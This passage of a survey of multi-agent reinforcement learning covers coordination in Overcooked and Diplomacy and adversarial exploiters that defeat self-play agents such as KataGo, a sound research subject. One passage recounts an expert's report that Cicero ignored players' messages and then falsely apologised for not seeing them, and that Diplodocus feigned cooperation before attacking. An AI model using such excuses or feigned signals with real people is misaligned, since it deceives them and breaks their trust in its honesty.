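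The same approach can find weaknesses in a finished agent. Lauffer and colleagues took a self-play agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself in Cramped Room and, without training it further, searched for a rational partner that would do badly with it. The partner they found reduced the score to 4.6 by going anticlockwise, while the agent's strategy relied on both players going clockwise. Carroll and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with people, but Lauffer and colleagues searched for it deliberately.

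In Forced Coordination, an agent trained with rational policy gradient worked almost perfectly with partners from every method tested when it picked up the onions. Other agents in that role could handle only one way of passing them. But Lauffer and colleagues tested only artificial partners, so it is unknown whether people would benefit. Training took about three times as long as with the ordinary cross-play penalty, and they have not proved that the method always leads to rational policies.

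### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

The agents described so far trained in the same kitchens where they later played. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varied the kitchen as well as the partner, by adapting MAESTRO, the method that chose opponents and maps together in laser tag. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens. As in MAESTRO, the agent trained with frozen earlier copies of itself, each with its own list of kitchens, but priority went to the partners and kitchens with the lowest scores instead of the highest estimated regret.

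In this cooperative game, MAESTRO itself increasingly selected easy kitchens. Choosing kitchens with low scores shifted practice towards hard ones, but, as You and colleagues acknowledge, a low score may mean that a kitchen is too difficult to learn from.

The researchers tested the agent on five new layouts, first with a simulated human and then with 20 students. It beat MAESTRO and two other methods on all five layouts with the simulated partner, but on only four with people. The exception was the hardest layout, where the students also showed no clear preference for the agent. The easier layouts let cooks work in separate areas, while the harder ones require them to share space without colliding. The gains with people may therefore come more from coping with new layouts than from better coordination. All the training partners were earlier versions of one agent, so their behavior was probably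 less varied than that of the partners in fictitious co-play.

In this study and the two that used human clones, gains with simulated partners mostly carried over to people, but they were sometimes smaller and did not appear on every layout. The human tests also mainly measured how well agents played with people who were new to them. Strouse and colleagues used one-minute games, and *CooT* (2025) had participants play one game with each of seven agents on each of three layouts. With more practice, people might learn to work around an inflexible agent, as some did in Cramped Room, and the differences between training methods could shrink.

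## Diplomacy: one newcomer among six players of another kind

In Overcooked, both cooks share one score, so a misunderstanding hurts them equally. The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with rivalry. Only one of its seven players can win outright, but players need one another's help to make much progress, and when two fail to coordinate, the other five usually benefit.

### Rules, scoring and support

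Each player commands the armies and fleets of one European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 locations, 34 of them supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit for each, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Each turn, all players secretly write one order for each of their units, and the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring location, support another unit or help carry an army across water. In the full game, players negotiate before writing their orders. In the version without messages, known as no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders.

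An outright winner earns a score of 1. If nobody wins, a common scoring rule gives a player i with C_i centres

C_i² / Σ_j C_j²

If the seven players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, for example, the leader scores 100/238, or 42.0%, and the player with 5 centres scores 10.5%. A player with twice as many centres as another gets four times the score. The scores always add up to 1, so equally good players average 1/7, about 14.3%.

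All units are equally strong, so a lone attack on a defended location fails. An attack supported by a second unit succeeds by two to one. The second unit may belong to another player, but its order has to name the exact move it supports. If France and Germany each have a unit next to the same enemy unit, each can either attack it or support the other's attack.

| | Germany attacks | Germany supports a French attack |
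|---|---|---|
| France attacks | Both attacks fail | France takes the location |
| France supports a German attack | Germany takes the location | Nothing happens |

The attack works only if the two orders match, and neither player sees the other's order in advance. This resembles the A-or-B coordination game in the first section, except that each player would rather be the one who takes the location. In a real game, players must also settle on whom to side with and where to attack, so agents that train together can develop any one of many sets of habits.

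### DORA and its exploiters in the two-player game

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn (an action here is a full set of orders), so the agent can't consider them all. In each position of a training game, it goes through four steps:

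1. A policy network suggests up to 50 actions for each player.
2. A value network estimates how good the resulting positions would be for each player.
3. An algorithm called regret matching uses these estimates to approximate an equilibrium for this one turn. It repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far.
4. The agent draws its action from the equilibrium, with some random exploration, and both networks learn from the result.

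The value network learns by the rule

V(s) ← (1 − α) V(s) + α [ r(s) + γ Σ_a σ(a) V(s_a) ]

Here σ(a) is the equilibrium probability that the players choose the combination of actions a, s_a is the resulting position, r(s) is the reward, α sets the speed of learning and γ is the weight on later rewards. V(s) therefore estimates a position's value if everyone keeps playing as DORA does, and it can be badly wrong when the other players play differently.

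DORA can't learn an action that its policy network never suggests. To find such actions, it also randomly changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in promising actions, then adds the variation that does best against the current equilibrium to the actions it considers. This applies the double-oracle idea described with PSRO to the actions of a single turn instead of whole policies. In one game against a person, the agent overlooked two Austrian actions, out of more than 4 million, that would drive out a French army. The final version of DORA finds them.

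The researchers first tested DORA in a zero-sum two-player variant, France against Austria. Five top players, ranked between 1st and 29th on webdiplomacy.net, practised against it as much as they liked and then played 26 games that counted. DORA averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. DORA chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, so the researchers can estimate how much better the chosen action did against the opponent's action than DORA's average choice would have done, and subtract the difference.

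They then trained exploiters against the fixed DORA agent. The best one started from DORA's networks and continued the same training, but computed a best response to DORA instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5% of games, and 85.8% when DORA also searched for extra actions during play. An exploiter trained with a more standard learning algorithm, which treated DORA as part of the environment, won 77.0%.

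An equilibrium policy would win half of its games averaged over both sides, so DORA's exploitability is at least 40.5 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues do not find this surprising, because an exploiter doesn't have to balance the probabilities of its own actions the way an equilibrium player does. Their exploiter could also look up DORA's action probabilities in each position before it moved, which people could not do. The result still shows that an agent can beat the best available people while playing far from equilibrium.

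Better training could in principle remove this weakness in the two-player game, but the zero-sum guarantee does not extend to seven players.

### One against six

For the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new DORA from scratch and compared it with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot adds a search for a one-turn equilibrium to networks trained on human games. HumanDNVI-NPU learns first from human games and then from self-play much like DORA's, but during training it considers only actions suggested by a frozen network that imitates people.

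Every game had one copy of one agent, the newcomer, and six copies of another. The table gives the newcomer's average score.

| Newcomer | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

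In some pairs, one agent is clearly ahead whichever of the two is in the majority. HumanDNVI-NPU scores 36.3% among six SearchBots, while a SearchBot scores 0.5% among six HumanDNVI-NPUs. A SearchBot retrained with HumanDNVI-NPU's newer network design scores only 13.9% among the original SearchBots, so the design explains little of the lead.

Neither DORA nor SearchBot clearly beats the other. One DORA among six SearchBots scores 11.0%, slightly below the SearchBots' average of 14.8% each. One SearchBot among six DORAs scores 1.1%, far below the DORAs' average of 16.5% each.

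DORA's ranking therefore depends heavily on whether it is tested in the majority or the minority. DORA and HumanDNVI-NPU look about equally strong in the majority, since a lone SearchBot scores around 1% or less against either. But as a newcomer among SearchBots, DORA scores less than a third of what HumanDNVI-NPU does. Only the minority test shows how an agent would do if it joined an existing group of players, as a new agent among people would.

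The researchers also trained a second DORA with a different random seed. The original scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the original. A seventh copy of the majority agent would have averaged 14.3%, so a newcomer from the other run scored roughly half to three quarters less, even though the two runs did not differ in training method or human data.

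### Many equilibria that do not mix

Bakhtin and colleagues explain these numbers by supposing that each training run approaches a different equilibrium. A larger version of the heads-or-tails game from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose seven players each show heads or tails, and each player in the minority pays 1 to each player in the majority. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, since anyone who switches alone loses 6. A player trained on heads loses 6 a round among six players trained on tails, and vice versa. Both kinds of player do well in the majority and badly in the minority, although neither is better at the game.

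In Diplomacy, a newcomer playing against six copies of another agent supports attacks that the copies don't make and gets no support for its own. The copies' orders match each other far more often, and some of the supply centres they gain together come from the newcomer.

Differences in playing strength also affect the scores. HumanDNVI-NPU scores 36.3% among six SearchBots, so by the reference-agent comparison from the first section, DORA falls at least 25.3 points short of what a newcomer can earn there. Some of that gap may come from weaker play rather than clashing habits. An agent trained from scratch without the search for new actions scored 3.5% among six SearchBots, and its score rose to 8.0% after a little more training with that search. It had presumably been missing good moves regardless of who its co-players were.

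DORA also did better among SearchBots (11.0%) than among copies of another DORA (7.5% or 3.2%), even though both DORAs were trained by the same method. The newcomer's habits may be unfamiliar to both groups, but a group of DORAs seems to be much better at punishing an outsider.

The evidence for separate equilibria is indirect. Regret matching is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium with seven players, and the researchers trained exploiters only in the two-player game. A single newcomer trained specifically against six DORAs might do well, in which case DORA's policy would be a set of shared conventions but not an equilibrium. The comparison of seeds also covers only two runs. Either way, an agent's success among its own copies did not carry over to other groups.

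Having more than two players is not enough to cause this problem. Self-play agents have beaten professionals at six-player poker, which Bakhtin and colleagues later described as highly adversarial. Poker players have little reason to coordinate, so a newcomer has fewer conventions to get wrong.

### More self-play, lower scores among human-like players

HumanDNVI-NPU's results partly support the idea that starting from human data helps find an equilibrium that people use. HumanDNVI-NPU did far better than DORA among both human-like agents, but self-play gradually undid the advantage. The next table shows scores among six SearchBots after different amounts of training. HumanDNVI is HumanDNVI-NPU without the frozen network, so the actions it considers can drift away from human play.

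| Training updates | HumanDNVI-NPU | HumanDNVI |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 36.3% | not reported |
| 100,000 | 34.3% | 20.5% |
| 300,000 | 28.4% | 18.6% |

Scores among six DipNets fell similarly, from 45.6% to 35.9% for HumanDNVI-NPU. The simplest explanation is that the agent improved against copies of itself while its play became less like people's. The best results came from freezing the suggestions and stopping early. The 36.3% may slightly overstate the agent's performance, because the matrix reports the 50,000-update version, which did best of the three against these same opponents.

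An earlier self-play agent had shown the same pattern. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, the team that built DipNet (Paquette and colleagues) found in 2019 that further self-play made its agent stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitate people.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Early stopping limits the drift but also cuts off useful learning. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, instead kept a pull towards human play throughout training. They first trained a network by behavioural cloning on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of the better-rated half of players. If τ is this imitation policy and u the usual expected reward, a player with policy π maximises

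u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

It grows especially large when π often chooses actions that people almost never choose. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the search for an equilibrium has settled, a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

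τ(a) exp( Q(a) / λ )

where Q(a) is the action's expected reward. Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer action is worth 0.02 more. With λ = 0.1, a player chooses the better action 12% of the time, which is close to human behaviour. With λ = 0.01, the share is 45%, and with λ = 0.0001 it is practically 100%.

The researchers' algorithm, DiL-piKL, draws each player's λ at random from a list on every step of the equilibrium search, so it doesn't assume that all players depart from the imitation policy to the same degree. A high λ represents a player who sticks to common human habits, and a low λ represents one who looks harder for the best move. The agent prepares for the whole mixture but chooses its own action with a low λ, so it plays to win while expecting the other players to behave mostly like people.

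This also changes what the value network learns. DORA's network estimates the value of a position as if DORAs will play the rest of the game. The new network learns from games among more or less human-like players, so it should better estimate positions where people will make the next moves.

The resulting agents are called Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. During test games, both used a wider range for their co-players and 0.0001 for themselves, with higher values on the first turn to make their openings more varied and human-like.

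BRBot, trained for comparison, is an approximate best response to the imitation policy. In its training games, one player is trained only to maximize reward and the other six follow the imitation policy, similar to how the Overcooked agent trained with a human clone. BRBot depends heavily on the accuracy of the imitation policy, and it can learn to exploit blunders that real people would not make. Diplodocus trains with co-players that have human habits but make fewer of these blunders.

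### Results among agents and people

The researchers used a mixed population because scores against a single kind of agent can be misleading. For example, an agent trained to exploit imitators may do well against them but poorly against other players. The researchers drew all seven players in each game at random from eight baseline agents and the agent under test, and ran 1,000 games for each test. They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each of four agents played 50 games against six people.

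| Agent | Score in mixed-agent population | Score among people | Elo rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

(The ranks are out of 43, counting the four agents and the 39 people who played at least five games. The margins are one standard error. DORA is a retrained version.)

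Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who had played more than two games. But Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, or to separate it clearly from BRBot on the tournament alone. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, which is less than the gap's standard error of nearly 6. It led DORA by 14 points, almost three times that gap's standard error, so the evidence that DORA is weaker among people is much stronger.

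Diplodocus clearly outscored BRBot in the mixed-agent population, by about 10 points, but led it by only 3 or 4 points among people. The mixed-agent population may have suited Diplodocus particularly well, since all eight baseline agents rely on imitation of human play and five of them use DiL-piKL, the same search method as Diplodocus. This could be one reason for the larger lead there, but chance could also account for the difference.

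Diplodocus needed both the new search and the new training. Using DiL-piKL during play did little or no better than the ordinary equilibrium search when the networks had learned only by imitation, but it raised scores substantially when they had been trained by self-play under the same penalty. An agent trained by self-play without the penalty, starting from human data, scored 15% in the mixed population, or 20% with the frozen network that suggested moves. The researchers also measured how often each agent's top choice matched the move a person had made in recorded games. As training went on, DORA and the unpenalised agent that started from human data matched human moves less often, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting them well as its scores rose.

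The tournament's conditions limit how far its results apply to ordinary games. Players knew that one player was a program but not which one, so they could not join forces against it or learn its style over several games. They were paid by the hour, which was meant to discourage collusion. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so earlier than planned.

### How the agents went wrong with people

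Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent they were judging, and their comments suggest why DORA did badly. One thought it misjudged what people were likely to do and did not allow for their wish to take revenge. When playing Turkey, it seemed to expect repeatedly that Russia would not attack. Another noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once without considering that this would turn them against it. These are the mistakes one would expect from an agent that makes its estimates as if everyone else played like DORA.

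BRBot, by contrast, offered support to almost everyone, sometimes in ways that helped other players take its own centres. One expert pointed out that players learn nothing from a signal of friendship sent to all of them. BRBot's training partners followed a fixed imitation policy, so they could not learn to distrust it. This may be why it offered support so freely, but the experts' comments do not establish that.

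All three experts named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak. Each expert had seen a different set of seven games per agent, so one may have seen its best games and another its worst. A recurring criticism of Diplodocus-High was that it kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already turned it down. It stayed close to human play on average but had not learned to adjust to individual players.

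### Players who learn from the agent

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by the expert player Markus Zijlstra that shows how much some of Diplodocus's success depended on how other players responded. When playing Germany, Diplodocus built mainly fleets, although people normally rely on armies. This left its border with France weak. Most French players could have attacked but did not, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat to them. If French players came to expect this opening and attacked, the same policy could fail badly.

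In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres in Austria, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical use but suggested that it wanted to cooperate. Zijlstra lowered his guard, and Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. The signal worked because a person could understand it. DORA had never learned from people, so nothing in particular would have led it to the same signal.

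Zijlstra changed his own play after meeting the agent. Under attack, he now gives up home centres more readily and heads for regions that are easier to defend, and he says this helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament. He still avoids its full German opening, even if it would raise his average, because it could ruin a game he would otherwise do well in. These are the recollections of one player, who had also helped to develop Cicero, another Diplomacy agent from the same company, Meta. But the published scores can't capture this kind of change, which turns people who play a fixed agent many times into a different test population.

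Cicero plays the full game, including the messages between players. Zijlstra recalls that it often stopped replying to a player whose plans it did not intend to follow, then apologised for not having seen the message in time. People usually accepted the excuse the first time, but it worked less well when repeated on the same person. A test in which each person meets the agent only once would miss this decline.

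### Recent agents and fixed majorities

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned a language model on games played by DipNet. They calculated the values of the moves with an equilibrium search that penalised departures from DipNet's human-like policy. The model writes the orders one unit at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, so it doesn't have to choose among all possible combinations at once. It was tested in games without messages, in which one agent played against six copies of another. The average scores across a population of five agents were 23.0% for DipLLM, 20.8% for Cicero, 6.6% for DNVI (an unpenalised agent that starts from human data), 5.7% for DORA and 1.8% for DipNet.

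DipLLM had not trained on Cicero's games, so its lead is some evidence that training towards human-like equilibrium play carries over to new opponents. The evidence is limited because Cicero had also learned from human games, and no agent in this comparison used the search that Cicero normally runs during play. In a separate test against six Cicero agents that did use search, DipLLM won more than the one game in seven expected if all players were equal. Xu and colleagues did not test DipLLM with people.

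They also left two weaker language-model agents out of the population to keep it competitive. This is reasonable, but it affects every average, just as the choice of entrants did in the prisoner's dilemma tournaments. DORA's 5.7% is not comparable with its 13% in the 2022 population, because the populations differed and DORA used search in the earlier test.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested general-purpose language models in the full game with no Diplomacy-specific training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models tended to score higher. OpenAI's o3 led Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points on the benchmark's scale, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.79). In the same test without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021).

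The researchers suggest that o3 plays more strongly when it has no negotiated promises to keep. With so few games, the change in its lead could also be partly chance. Since the majority was always the same small model, the results show how well each newcomer does against Devstral-Small. A different majority might cooperate with other partners and act on other promises. DORA's scores show how much a ranking can change when the other six players change.

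## Go: an opponent trained to beat one fixed agent

In two-player Diplomacy, DORA beat leading human players but lost about 90% of its games to an exploiter, an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Training an exploiter tests an agent's worst case by searching for the opponent that does the most damage, rather than averaging results over a population. Go and the simulated sports below are two-player zero-sum games, in which equilibrium play would protect an agent from any exploiter, but self-play had not produced equilibrium play. Most of the exploiters in this section won despite being poor players of the game itself.

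### Simulated athletes and an opponent on the ground

*Adversarial Policies* describes attacks on agents that control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. The robots play three games: a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and two wrestlers compete in a sumo ring. Other researchers had trained the agents by self-play, against randomly chosen earlier versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each exploiter trained against one fixed agent for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long, and received a reward only for the final result.

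An ordinary self-play blocker stops the runner in 47% of games. The exploiter stops it in 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The exploiter in the penalty game doesn't stand up either. In sumo a fallen robot loses, so the exploiter kneels in the middle of the ring. One of the three self-play wrestlers falls over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the exploiter wins 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary self-play opponents do.

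To find out how the blocker won, the researchers hid its position from the runner by replacing that information with a constant, a typical starting position. They left everything else unchanged.

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that can see it | Wins against a runner that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter | 86% | About 1% |

Without this information, the runner does worse against an ordinary blocker but far better against the exploiter. The exploiter therefore wins by affecting what the runner observes rather than by getting in its way.

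Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, although it looks like the problem of unfamiliar states described in the first section. Opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of games in running and sumo, although they won as many as 30% to 50% in the penalty game. The researchers also recorded the activity inside the agents' networks. It differed most from the activity seen with ordinary opponents when the agents faced the exploiter, but it was almost as unusual when they faced the random opponent. The agents could cope with most strange behaviour, but the exploiter had found the particular kinds that made them fail.

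The researchers suspected that an exploiter does better when it controls more of what its opponent observes. They repeated the sumo game with four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24, and the exploiters did much worse. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Further training against the exploiter cut its wins over the runner from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the exploiter lost its ability to deal with an ordinary blocker. When the researchers trained a runner against both opponents, the ordinary blocker won 57% of games, up from 48%. New exploiters trained against the two retrained runners won at least as often as the first exploiter had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so unlike the first exploiter, they needed physical contact. The researchers take this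 as a sign that repeating this training could eliminate attacks that depend on confusion.

These robots were less capable than people, so their weaknesses might disappear in stronger agents. Researchers can test that idea on Go programs, which play far better than any human.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

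KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program uses this network to search possible continuations before choosing a move. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make the program stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that, without search, the strongest KataGo network at the time matched a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it was much stronger than the best humans.

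They trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of it. The method resembles KataGo's own training, with three changes:

1. The exploiter plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. If it also learned from KataGo's, it would become an imitation of KataGo.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could therefore query the network about any position, but they had no access to its internal weights.
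3. It meets weak versions of KataGo first, then later versions and finally versions with more search, moving on when it wins often enough. The exploiter's network starts out random and would otherwise lose nearly every game.

Training the first exploiter took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won on a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the exploiter still had a few stray stones in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stones meant the territory didn't count. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the exploiter lost all 1,000 test games.

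They repeated the training against this protected version, and the second exploiter found a much deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the exploiter's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. A person would see the danger and capture the inner group first. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

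The second exploiter won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the ban on early passing hadn't caused the weakness. More search helped KataGo, but the exploiter still won 82% of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits and 72% of 50 games against it with ten million, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The exploiter used only 600 visits and gained nothing from using more.

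### Why strength is not a single ladder

The exploiter that beat KataGo also lost to human amateurs. Ratings such as Elo can't describe this. Under Elo, a player who wins 97.3% of games should be rated higher than the opponent by

400 log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 points

The exploiter's rating would therefore have to be about 620 points above KataGo's. KataGo's would have to be far above those of amateurs, and theirs would have to be above the exploiter's. A single rating per player cannot meet all three conditions, just as it could not rank rock, paper and scissors.

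Wang and colleagues treat this cycle as evidence that they found a specific weakness, because a program that beat KataGo by being better at Go overall would also beat amateurs. Some earlier theorists had argued that such cycles become rarer in real games as players get stronger, which would make self-play safer at high skill levels. Strong players who learned in similar ways may rank in a fairly consistent order, but one of them can still lose to a player outside that group.

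KataGo's weaknesses also changed as it grew stronger during training, with some disappearing and others appearing. An exploiter that beat the latest network did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against an even earlier, weaker one. Attacks that beat that early version failed against later ones.

KataGo's public ratings have a similar limit. They come from about two million games between its own networks, which may inflate them slightly, according to KataGo's website. The project uses varied networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but the networks all come from related training, so the ratings can't reveal a weakness that all of them share.

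The exploiter's results give a lower limit for KataGo's exploitability. Equilibrium play would guarantee KataGo half of its games if each side played black equally often, but with 4,096 visits it won 2.7%. Its exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 47 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50. With ten million visits, it is at least 22 points.

### Training on known attack positions

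In December 2022, KataGo's developers added the attack to training by starting 0.08% of self-play games from handwritten positions in which a ring was already forming. Online players then found other versions of the attack, and the developers added more positions, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the exploiter, now against the new network, and its win rate rose to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

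In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that had more than twice as much of this defensive training. According to their introduction, the original exploiter never beat the defended program, but further training brought its win rate back to 92%, using only 8% as much computation as the defence. The win rates the paper reports with stated amounts of search are lower. One exploiter won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data, and another exploiter then won 75% against the May 2024 network, also at 4,096 visits. Both exploiters used slightly different rings.

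The researchers also found an attack that doesn't need a ring. They started a new exploiter from an early stage of the original's training, before it had learned the ring strategy, so that it could find a different one. The new exploiter sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, apparently to capture one back. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and this rule blocks the recapture, so one of the exploiter's groups that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under the rule, and its network receives a list of the forbidden moves, but the exploiter still won 91% of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits.

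### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defence against one attack leaves others open, so Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training the defender and training the exploiter. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original exploiter. In each round, they first trained the defender until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest in self-play. They then trained the exploiter against the improved defender, and repeated the cycle nine times.

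With 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the exploiter it was training with. It also beat the earlier exploiters, because its training data included games from previous rounds. But the last exploiter won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

An attacker from outside the series is a fairer test of the defence. The researchers trained one against only the final defender, again starting from an early version of the original exploiter. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and longer training didn't help. Another new exploiter, which started from the fully trained original, won 91% at 512 visits and also failed when the defender searched more. The original exploiter had beaten the undefended KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so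 the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to exploit at that level of search.

The defence also made KataGo weaker against a conventional opponent. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the final defender.

All the exploiters in the series, and both of the new ones, attacked rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person would find these differences slight and the correct reply about equally easy in each case. The defenders learned to handle the versions they had faced, but not ring attacks in general. This may be partly because each exploiter started from the previous one, so the series had less variety than nine separate searches would have. More variety would take even more computation, and the attacks already took 18 times as much as the defence.

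### A different network design

KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail when the group forms a large ring. This explanation was plausible because other strong Go programs had the same weakness and mostly used the same type of network.

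Tseng and colleagues tested it with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original exploiter, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A version that continued its training against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. So the convolutional design can't be the only cause. The researchers think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, because an agent that has played only opponents with its own strength and way of judging positions may never explore the situations in which that judgement fails. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer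 would do better.

### What more search changes

In the table below, the compute column gives Tseng and colleagues' estimates of the exploiter's total training compute as a share of the defender's. The last two columns give the exploiter's win rate at two amounts of search by the defender.

| Defender | Exploiter | Compute | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
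| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% at 512 | Lower |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
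| After nine rounds | New exploiter | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | 78% at 65,536 |

More search helped every defender for which the table has two figures, but by very different amounts. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated the new exploiter's wins against the nine-round defender, while about 2,400 times as much lowered the original exploiter's win rate by only 25 percentage points. A result at one setting is therefore a poor guide to how much additional search would help. At all these settings, the defenders play well above the ordinary human level, except perhaps the transformer. Tseng and colleagues put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 network at 64 visits.

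The May 2024 network lost more often than the December 2023 one, although it had received more defensive training. The two networks faced different exploiters, so the later one isn't necessarily weaker.

The transformer result is less alarming than the others in that its exploiter took more than four times as much computation as the defender, mostly because it inherited the original exploiter's training. The result shows that the new design has the weakness, but not that finding it from scratch would take little computation.

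### AlphaStar's league

Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population may be more robust than self-play. One of their examples is the league that DeepMind built for AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Policy-space response oracles also train against a growing population, but the league, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019), also trains exploiters alongside the agents it is meant to improve.

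The league has three kinds of learner. Main agents are the ones intended for use. Main exploiters train to beat the current main agents, and practise against earlier versions when they hardly ever beat the current ones. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. The league regularly stores frozen copies of all three kinds as future opponents. After its copy is stored, a main exploiter restarts from a network trained on human games, and a league exploiter sometimes does too. These restarts encourage new attacks, whereas in the nine rounds of Go training, each exploiter continued training from the previous one.

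Matchmaking decides how often each stored opponent appears. If x is the learner's probability of beating an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose p = 2 and a learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of games. An alternative weight, x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents and gives 18%, 50% and 32%. It suits an exploiter that would learn little from losing every game.

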